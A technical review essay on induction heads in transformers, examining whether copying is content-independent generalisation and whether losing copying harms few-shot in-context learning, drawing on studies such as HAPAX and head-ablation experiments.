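Copying is a form of generalisation, because transformers can copy sequences that were not in their training data. It depends on content more than the usual description of induction heads suggests. The rule behind an induction head applies to any tokens, but trained heads also respond to similarity and meaning, and a model's final prediction depends on both what it has memorised and what it can copy.

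Hernandez and colleagues use copying as a measure of generalisation, and they interpret its decline as a shift from generalising to memorising. Together with what Olsson and colleagues say about induction heads, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] holds whatever A and B are.
2. A model that follows this rule can therefore predict sequences it has never seen.
3. Success on unseen sequences by means of a rule is generalisation.
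4. Copying is therefore a form of generalisation that does not depend on content.

The copying rule doesn't refer to any particular token. But it predicts correctly only where the text continues an earlier pattern, so a model that copies can wrongly predict "Dursley" after "Mrs" at the first mention of Mrs Potter.

"Independent of content" can also describe three different things:

- The algorithm, which is the rule as written.
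- The trained head, whose weights only approximate the rule and may do so better for some tokens than for others.
- The behaviour, which is the model's final prediction and includes contributions from memory and from other heads.

### One changed word

A familiar phrase with one word changed distinguishes copying from memory. Suppose a shop sign in a story reads "better late than clever", and a few pages later a character starts to quote it with "better late than". A model predicts "never" if it relies on its memory of the proverb and "clever" if it copies from the story.

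The table gives invented logits for this case and two others. To keep the arithmetic simple, each case has only two possible next words, the one that followed last time and one rival.

| Phrase that recurs | Lead from memory | Boost from the induction head | Probability of the word that followed last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| better late than never | +6 | +4 | Over 99.9% |
| better late than clever | −6 | +4 | 12% |
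| blick tove than prunt | 0 | +4 | 98% |

The head adds the same amount in every row, so the algorithm and the trained head are independent of content here. The behaviour still depends on content, because memory helps in one row and interferes in another.

A different model might have a head that responds less strongly to familiar phrases. If the head's boost for "clever" were only +2, the probability would be about 2% instead of 12%. That low probability could come from a weak head or a strong memory, and a researcher would have to measure the head's attention and its direct effect on the logits for each phrase to tell which.

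In Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' test with swapped image labels, memory and context also give different answers. In the *Harry Potter* test of copying, memory and context give the same answer, but changing the names in the paragraph would make the answers differ.

### Sequences outside the training distribution

Small models can learn a copying rule that works beyond the kind of data they trained on. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. A segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice in the sequence, and random tokens filled the rest. Some tokens were far more common than others. Every training step used new sequences.

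The model was tested on sequences in which all tokens were equally common and the segment had 25 tokens. At first it just predicted the most common tokens from training, which reduced its errors on sequences like those in training but not on the test sequences. Around step 2,000, its errors on both kinds fell abruptly. A one-layer model never got beyond predicting common tokens.

The model had almost certainly never seen the test segments, because there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible segments of just ten tokens. Its success therefore can't be explained by memorised segments.

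The weights suggest why the rule worked for every token. In the first layer, one matrix determines what the head writes about the previous token, and in the second layer, another determines how the head compares the current token with that information. Call them W_OV and W_QK. At the same point in training, their product came to resemble a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise:

W_QK W_OV ≈ λI + noise

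If *x* is the vector for the current token and *y* the vector for the token before some candidate, the attention score is then approximately

xᵀ W_QK W_OV y ≈ λ x · y

For vectors of equal length, this is highest when *x* and *y* point in the same direction, as they do when the two tokens are the same. The head therefore doesn't need a separate entry for each token. Song and colleagues also compared the ten most important directions in the two matrices and found that they went from nearly unrelated to closely aligned as the errors fell.

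The experiment changed token frequency and segment length but introduced no new tokens. A vocabulary of 64 has only 4,096 possible pairs, and the model had probably seen most of them. The result is good evidence that a trained head can follow the rule on new sequences, but it doesn't show what the head would do with a token absent from training.

A model doesn't always learn the rule, even with this simple task. Song and colleagues also trained models on repeated segments from a fixed pool, so that the same segments recurred across training examples. As they reduced the pool from 1,000 segments to 750, the model took longer to generalise. With fewer than 740, it had not learned the rule after 20,000 steps. Models trained on small pools could memorise the segments, and their attention patterns looked very different.

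Copying would have worked just as well on those training sequences, so a model can fail to learn the copying rule even when it fits the training data. A repeated subset does similar damage in language models. The main difference is that every training sequence used the pool, whereas most of the text in Hernandez and colleagues' main experiments was new.

### How long a string can a small transformer copy?

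*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a small transformer can, in principle, copy extremely long strings. Its construction extends the induction rule from matching one token to matching *n*. At each step, the model takes the last *n* tokens it has produced, finds the same *n* tokens in the original string, and outputs the token that follows them. This can fail only if some run of *n* tokens occurs more than once in the original.

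For an alphabet of D tokens, they show that a two-layer transformer can do this for strings of up to Dⁿ tokens, with a width that grows only in proportion to *n* log D. If the string is uniformly random and has L tokens, the probability that the copy contains any error is less than

L² / Dⁿ

For 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of 26, matching five letters at a time keeps this probability below about 8%, and matching eight keeps it below 5 in a million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, matching a single token is enough for the 25-token sequences that researchers use to score induction heads, because it keeps the probability below 1.25%. For 1,000 tokens, matching one token gives no guarantee, but matching two keeps the probability below 0.04%.

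The proof applies to any distribution of strings, so the choice of tokens matters only because it affects how often the same run of tokens recurs. Runs recur often in ordinary text. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, "The Dursleys had" is followed once by "a small son" and once by "everything", so matching only those three words doesn't determine which continuation a head should copy.

A smaller example from the same paragraph shows a model using more than counts of earlier continuations. Before the second "Dursleys", "ley" has followed "Durs" three times and "leys" once. A model that relied only on these counts would give "leys" a probability of 25%, but Hernandez and colleagues' two-layer control gave it 44%. The word "The", which precedes the plural but not the singular, probably helped.

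The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 random letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Accuracy depended heavily on how the model represented positions. It was almost perfect when some heads could attend only to the last few tokens and the others could attend equally well at any distance. With two other methods, accuracy declined gradually as the strings got longer, and with rotary encoding, which many language models use, it declined much faster.

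Length and position can therefore limit copying even when the content is random. The best of these models also behaved much as the construction predicts. Jelassi and colleagues planted a second copy of a short run of letters in the string, usually followed by a different letter. Accuracy stayed about the same for runs of up to four letters and fell for longer runs, and the overall pattern matched that of a perfect rule that looks up five letters at a time.

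Language models trained on ordinary text depend more on content. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia models two copies of a passage from the web, followed by its first word, and asked for a third copy. The models made an exact copy less often when the researchers shuffled the words of the passage. The words were the same, so the models must have benefited from their normal order.

This effect may be small for each token. The researchers counted a copy as correct only if every token was right. A model that predicts each token with 99.9% accuracy copies a 300-token passage perfectly 74% of the time, but one with 99.5% accuracy does so only 22% of the time. A slight advantage from grammar could therefore produce a large difference in this measure.

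### Marcus's test for a rule

Psychologists were debating whether neural networks can learn rules of this kind long before transformers existed. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that people readily extend universal rules to unfamiliar items. For example, someone who learns that "blicket" is a verb can form "blicketing" without having heard it. He argued that the networks then popular in psychology could not learn to do this for items outside the range of their training examples.

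His simplest case is the identity function, f(x) = x, whose output is a copy of its input. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he gives four training examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

People asked what output goes with the input 1111 nearly always answer 1111. But 1110 fits the examples equally well, because the last digit of every output was 0. A network with a separate node for each digit may well answer 1110, because nothing in training would lead it to connect the last input node to the last output node.

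For Marcus, a rule is an operation over variables that works the same way whether or not the item is familiar. A lookup table doesn't qualify, however many entries it has. His objection was about learning, since he accepted that a network with the right weights could represent the identity function. But he regarded such a network as an implementation of symbolic rules, not an alternative to them.

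Marcus supported the psychological side of the argument with an experiment on seven-month-old infants. They listened for two minutes to sequences that shared a pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then heard sequences of new syllables. They looked longer towards the source of the sound when the new sequences broke the pattern. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can extract abstract rules. McClelland and Plaut replied that infants could have used statistical information instead. The wider disagreement continued two decades later, when Berent and Marcus objected, in *No integration without structured representations*, to an attempt to reconcile the two traditions.

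Later work showed that not all neural networks have this limitation. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, found that convolutional networks can learn the identity function and apply it to features absent from training. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from the first three digits can carry over to the fourth. Supporters of Marcus could say that the shared weights build part of the rule into the network, but the experiment shows that a network can pass his test without a programmer writing the rule.

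### Do induction heads pass the test?

Transformers also share their weights across positions, so an induction head does not have to learn to copy from position 12 and position 300 separately. The experiments with longer strings show that the representation of positions can still interfere with copying. Copying different tokens is harder, because each token has its own vector and training has to find weights that work for all of them.

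Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, applied Marcus's criticism to transformers. They proved that a sufficiently wide transformer trained on enough varied examples can learn to classify patterns of symbols that were not in its training data, such as whether two new symbols are the same. They also proved that ordinary fully connected networks can't do this, however much data they are trained on.

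Copying a new symbol was harder than recognising a pattern. In the simplest version of the task, a network learns that A goes with A and B with B, and must then produce D when given D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, as the vectors for the symbols get longer, the first steps of training improve the prediction for D less and less. The proof covers only the start of training in a network with a single attention layer, but copying also failed in their experiments as the vectors got longer.

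The reason lies in what each training example changes. If e_k is the vector for symbol *k*, learning to copy that symbol adds a multiple of e_k e_kᵀ to the matrix that determines what the head writes. After training on K symbols, the matrix is approximately

M = c (e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + … + e_K e_Kᵀ)

This matrix acts as a lookup table. When the vectors have many dimensions, a new symbol's vector is nearly at right angles to all the others, so the matrix maps it to nearly zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fixed this by adding *b*I to the matrix, where I is the identity matrix and *b* is a number that each head learns. Training on examples of A and B then also teaches the network to copy D.

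An induction head can work as a lookup table or as a rule over variables, depending on its weights. If its matrices resemble the identity, it treats every vector the same way, as Marcus required. If they contain a separate term for each trained token, the head may behave just like an identity-like head on those tokens but fail on a new one. The usual tests with random tokens can't distinguish the two, because the tokens occurred in training even though the sequences did not.

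The distinction may be less sharp in a language model, which has many more tokens than dimensions. If token vectors have *d* entries and point in random directions, the squared overlap between two of them averages 1/*d*. With K trained tokens, a new token's vector would then get about K/*d* times as much strength from the table as a single term gives its own token. For 100 trained tokens and 768 entries, that is 13%. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and its smallest version uses 768 entries, so a new token would get about 65 and a trained one about 66. With enough terms, the table becomes close to the identity.

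Real token vectors are neither random nor equally well trained, so this is only a reason to expect partial success. There is also some direct evidence. Song and colleagues found that in pretrained models, the product of W_QK and W_OV from the strongest induction heads and previous-token heads also has large diagonal entries. Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw strong diagonals in some GPT-2 heads too. When they trained GPT-2 from scratch with two extra identity terms in each head, one for attention and one for copying, perplexity on a large set of Wikipedia articles fell from 16.83 to 16.40, so ordinary training evidently doesn't make full use of the identity.

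Tokens that rarely occur in training are the natural place to look for copying failures, but researchers tend to leave them out. Olsson and colleagues excluded the least common tokens from their random sequences. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tokens of real documents instead of sampling from the whole vocabulary, to avoid undertrained tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how to detect such tokens automatically, so testing whether induction heads can copy them should be feasible.

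Anand and colleagues found that language models lose much of their ability to use untrained vectors as training continues. They did not test copying, but their finding gives some reason to expect that models would copy such vectors poorly.

### Similar tokens and whole words

An identity-like matrix makes a head independent of token identity but sensitive to similarity. The score λ x · y is high for two identical vectors and fairly high for two similar ones. If the vectors for "Dursley" and "Dursleys" are close, a head that matches on one will also attend to text that followed the other.

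Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads could support more general abilities by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. In their notation, this fuzzy rule completes [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* is similar to A and B\* to B. What counts as similar depends on what the model has learned about the tokens. Although generality and independence of content are often treated as one idea, a head that works this way is more general than one that copies exactly, but less independent of content.

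Feucht and colleagues found heads in large language models that copy whole words by their meaning. They call these concept induction heads, as opposed to token induction heads. To identify them, they gave the model a random sequence, a word of several tokens, and then the same sequence again. They took each head's output at the end of the second copy, where the model was about to repeat the word, and inserted it into a run in which other tokens replaced the first copy and the word.

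If a head raised the probability of a word's second token, it was probably carrying information about the whole word. Token heads raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Few heads ranked highly on both measures. As a check, Feucht and colleagues also looked for heads that promoted the second of several random tokens. They found some, but the largest effects were less than a third as strong as those for real words.

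The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2-7B was about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attended to the first part, "window", while its concept heads attended to the last part, "ane", where a model usually gathers information about the whole word. The division isn't complete, since one of the strongest token heads also paid considerable attention to the ends of words.

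Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average. They tested the model on lists of ten items, which it had to repeat, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Heads disabled | Repeating nonsense | Repeating English words | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Little change | Little change |
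| Concept heads | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, while the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The table shows why content matters to a model's behaviour even if token heads work the same way on any content. Either route can copy English words, but only token heads can copy nonsense. A model with damaged token heads would therefore appear to copy English much better than random tokens.

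Disabling token heads made two Llama models paraphrase longer passages instead of copying them exactly. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of these heads in Llama-2-7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it kept the meaning but changed wording such as "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B, with the same number disabled, rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact expression.

Song and colleagues found a related dependence on familiarity when they removed 50 induction heads from each of several language models. One task was to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Another was to assign objects to categories such as "sport" or "plant" after seeing examples. Removing the heads had little effect on ordinary prompts, but accuracy fell sharply when arbitrary symbols replaced the names or categories. Removing 50 random heads reduced accuracy much less.

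They suggest that models answer the ordinary prompts from memorised facts. That is plausible for categories, because a model has already learned that tennis is a sport. It is a poor explanation for the names, because you can't tell from memorised facts which of two people received something in a newly written sentence. Other heads that handle familiar names, perhaps including concept heads, seem a better explanation.

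### When a model should not repeat

Meaning can also determine whether a model copies. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studies sentences in which naming the same country twice is natural. If Mary may study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France, a summary of her options can naturally end with a second "France". The repetition sounds odd if the earlier text says only that she is thinking about the three countries, and about France in particular.

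People completed the summary with the repeated word 72% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second. Most of the larger language models also repeated the word when the context called for it and avoided it otherwise. In the second case, the smallest model, Pythia-70M, often did what the researchers call "dumb copying", repeating the most recent country and producing phrases like "Germany or Germany".

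To see how the larger models distinguish the cases, Boguraev and colleagues took the internal vectors for the two mentions of "France" and inserted each at an ambiguous mention in another text. The vector from the philosophy option made the model more likely to continue with philosophy, and the other made mathematics more likely. The two vectors represented the same token but contained different information about its context. Induction heads attended selectively to the mentions that fitted the context.

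An induction head in a two-layer model compares vectors that mostly encode token identity, whereas in a deep model it compares vectors to which earlier layers have added context. The head's calculation may be just as general in the deep model, but its inputs, and therefore its results, depend on what the text means.

Surface order still mattered. The models were more likely to produce the second "France" if the earlier text had "Germany or France" instead of "France or Germany", as one would expect from a head that matches "Germany or" and copies the next word. This pair's order had the largest effect in small models. In larger models, it mattered more whether the whole summary followed the order of the earlier text. Human participants showed no significant effect of order.

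The difference between token heads and concept heads is especially important for Hernandez and colleagues' results. Their copying loss measures only how well a model predicts the exact next token, and their prefix-matching score uses random tokens, which concept heads do little to copy. A large model trained on repeated text could do badly on both measures and still preserve a passage's meaning, as Llama-2-7B did when it paraphrased.

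## Does losing copying mean losing other in-context abilities?

A model can lose much of its ability to copy and still learn many tasks from examples in its context, though this is less certain for models damaged by repeated text. If induction heads drive most in-context learning, the damage that Hernandez and colleagues found is a sign of much wider harm, but the harm may be narrow if other heads are responsible for most of it.

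Researchers disagree partly because they use "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson and colleagues mean that loss falls as the context gets longer. Many others mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new case. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo".

### The case for a wide role

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They graded the strength of their own evidence:

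| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence grades fall with model size because the best evidence comes from removing heads, which the researchers did only in small models. In a model without MLPs, the gain from context is essentially a sum of contributions from attention heads, so removing a head measures its share fairly well. With MLPs, part of the gain can come from interactions between MLPs and heads, so the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret.

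For large models, the main evidence is that induction heads and over 75% of the final gain from context appear in the same short period of training. But large models have more heads, so other multi-layer circuits may form at the same time, and above some size these could contribute more than induction heads do. The smeared-key experiment doesn't rule this out, and Olsson and colleagues rate it as weak evidence for large models.

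They also found induction heads that seem to take part in few-shot learning. They gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number marked one of four categories, depending on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Evenly spread attention would give about 25% if the four categories were equally common. The same head passed the copying test on random tokens. A few chosen examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much of a large model's few-shot learning depends on them.

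### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the missing experiment on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head for prefix matching and disabled the top 1% or 3% by replacing each head's output with its average over unrelated text. That is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

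The models had to label sequences from examples in the prompt. In the letter task, "Foo" marked sequences with a repeated pair, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marked random letters. In the word task, the labels stood for pairings of categories, such as a fruit with an animal. Prompts contained ten examples for two labels and 20 for four. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% disabled | Random 1% | Top 3% disabled | Random 3% |
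|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, words, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, words, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, words, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The letter task is a questionable test of learning from examples because its sequences contain repetition. After X H X, an induction head predicts H. A model without these heads may fail to detect the pattern in a sequence, even if it could have learned which label goes with it. The word task avoids this problem. For two labels, Crosbie and Shutova also made sure that no example shared a word with the query, so matching identical words could not help.

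Disabling the top induction heads in Llama-3-8B (1% of all heads) reduced the accuracy gained from ten in-context examples on some ordinary language tasks. The gain fell by 63.8% on telling subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% when random heads were disabled. On a sentiment task it fell by 113%, so the examples made the model slightly less accurate than it was without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception in this model, with no clear difference between disabling induction heads and disabling random ones.

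In another test, they left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would predict, such as from a colon to the labels that followed earlier colons. Accuracy usually fell about as far as when they disabled the heads completely, and in InternLM2-20B it mostly fell further. This shows that it matters what the heads attend to, but not that they simply copy it, because a head that works out the task from the examples would probably need to attend to the same labels.

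Two other studies compared the effects of removing induction heads and random heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences when their induction heads were removed, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling induction heads greatly reduced the performance of a model that processes both speech and text, while disabling heads with little prefix matching slightly improved it.

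### Function-vector heads

Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples define. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that extracting this information as a vector and adding it to the model's computation makes the model do the task, such as naming capitals, without useful examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads as follows:

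1. They averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer defined the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with the average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The top 2% of heads on this measure were mostly different from the top 2% for induction. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so disabling many induction heads will also disable some function-vector heads.

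To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

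This result weakens the case for a wide role for induction heads, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations. The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right label is normally among the examples, so a model can copy it from a similar example. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation, the answer is usually a new word. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison also excludes heads that score high on both measures from both groups, so it does not show what those heads contribute.

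The loss at later tokens gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the difference was less clear in the largest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* likewise reports that disabling function-vector heads harmed predictions more early in a text, but that induction heads became more important later, where there is more preceding text to copy.

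The two kinds of head may also be linked in training. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may help the more complex function-vector heads form. If function-vector heads could not form without them, a model that never formed good induction heads might never learn tasks from examples either.

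### Training a model without an incentive to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested this possibility with a training method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, a token did not count towards the loss if it completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. In symbols, they left out token *j* whenever

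(x_(j−1), x_j) = (x_(i−1), x_i) for some earlier position *i*

For example, when "Durs" appears again and "ley" follows as before, the model reads both tokens but gets no training signal for predicting "ley". The rule removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

The HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether this was only because it had fewer training targets, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps, omitting the same number of targets at random. At that point the ordinary model copied with 93.7% accuracy, the randomly masked model with 93.5% and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. The choice of which tokens to omit clearly caused the gap, at least early in training.

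The HAPAX model still learned some copying without any direct reward for it. If the ordinary model stayed near 94% accuracy, the HAPAX model finished at about a third, well above its level at step 5,000.

The rule removes the incentive to copy and also gives the model an incentive to suppress copying. When a token recurs, the loss covers only the cases in which something new follows it, so the model can lower its loss by making earlier continuations less likely. The model's heads are consistent with this account. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that should come next, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. These heads still attended to the right position, which shows how a model can lose copying without a matching loss of prefix matching.

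### Few-shot learning without much copying

The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that call for an answer of the model's own, such as forming a past tense or naming a capital. Each prompt had five examples. In some of these tasks there are only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the test with examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The average accuracies in percent were:

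| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about text (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
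| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The two models had nearly equal overall scores with ordinary prompts. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it did better on 26 of 28. Both models were also more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples as well as their stored knowledge.

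The 22.1% and 15.1% do not measure which model learns tasks better, because the test penalises copying. If a task has only two labels and the right one is missing, every example has the wrong label, and a model that tends to copy will do worse than a guess. The ordinary model could still recognise a positive review, but its accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7% in this test, probably because it was copying labels.

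The fairest comparison uses tasks whose answers rarely repeat, since copying answers from the examples neither helps nor hurts much there. The HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary model on most of these tasks. It scored 78.2% on past tenses, compared with the ordinary model's 55.3%, and 42.3% on capital cities, compared with 29.6%. It did worse at capitalising a word (59.0% compared with 78.2%), where the answer is almost a copy of the input. These results are good evidence that a model can learn many such tasks without strong copying, though both models were poor at translation and synonyms.

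Classification is different because the model normally has to answer with one of the labels in the prompt. With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment was only 17.4%. It also did badly when the question contained the answer. When asked for the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. In many practical uses of language models, such as finding a name in a document, the answer is also in the prompt.

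Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and disabling them still reduced its few-shot accuracy. Function-vector heads can therefore form without strong induction heads suddenly forming first. But some prefix matching remained, so the experiment doesn't show that they can form without any prefix matching.

The main comparison used a single random seed. Two more seeds gave similar patterns, but those runs used different hardware and numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also gave similar results, scoring 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% with ordinary training on the standard prompts.

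Şahin and colleagues got a less favourable result with a stricter version of the method, which also left out tokens that completed a *similar* pair and so removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. Random-token copying ended up 89% below the ordinary model's level, and accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. As the researchers point out, the stricter rule probably removed a lot of useful training unrelated to copying. But they ran no control with 52.5% of the tokens masked at random, so it remains possible that inexact copying helps few-shot learning more than exact copying does.

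Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by adding strings of 20 random tokens, each immediately repeated, to the training data while keeping total computation fixed. This made induction heads more active in models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, but few-shot results hardly changed. On standard benchmarks, the best of their billion-parameter variants scored 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. On simpler tasks that involve applying a function to a word, the natural-text model did best.

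Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still harmed few-shot learning more than disabling random heads did, especially in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that their added strings produced largely redundant induction heads. A model can thus depend on its induction heads without gaining much from more of them.

### What does the in-context learning score measure?

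The HAPAX results also cast doubt on the score that Olsson and colleagues used. The ordinary model's score rose suddenly, while the HAPAX model's score got worse during training even as its few-shot accuracy improved. In the additional seeds, the ordinary model's score peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600. Few-shot accuracy, measured with the right answer kept out of the examples, stayed below 3% in both models until about step 3,000.

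Şahin and colleagues then calculated the score only from texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could have been copied. The ordinary model's score no longer rose suddenly, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The usual score therefore mostly reflects copying, since many tokens in ordinary text complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text.

This makes the case for a wide role for induction heads partly circular. Olsson and colleagues' evidence from timing, smeared keys and disabled heads all relies on this score, and heads that copy would be expected to account for gains from copying. Their examples of translation and pattern matching do not have this problem, but there are few of them.

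### From HAPAX to overfitting

The HAPAX results show that a model can be poor at copying without being poor at few-shot learning. This may not carry over to models trained on heavily repeated text, because their poor copying has a different cause. HAPAX removes the reward for copying, so the model can use its weights for other things. Repeated text leaves most of that reward in place, but memorised passages may take up weights that copying needs. Memorisation could weaken function-vector heads in the same way.

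Another difference is that HAPAX raised the loss more than repeated text did. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model had a validation loss of 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the randomly masked one. In Hernandez and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, 10% repeats raised the test loss by only about 0.2 nats. Part of HAPAX's increase comes from its bias against repetition, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the gap makes it unlikely that moderate amounts of repeated text damage copying in large models as badly as HAPAX does.

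Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed general in-context learning or performance on Python code, which is also evidence against a broad collapse. But they didn't test few-shot tasks, and nobody appears to have looked for function-vector heads in models trained on a repeated subset.

In an ordinary model, previous-token heads perform the first step of induction and also support other abilities. When Şahin and colleagues disabled the two strongest of these heads in the ordinary model, its accuracy fell almost to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually. A model that learns without much copying can evidently rely on more heads. In an ordinary model, few-shot learning could suffer along with copying if memorising repeated text weakens the previous-token heads. If it weakens only the later induction heads, few-shot learning may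 survive largely intact, except where the answer has to come from the prompt.
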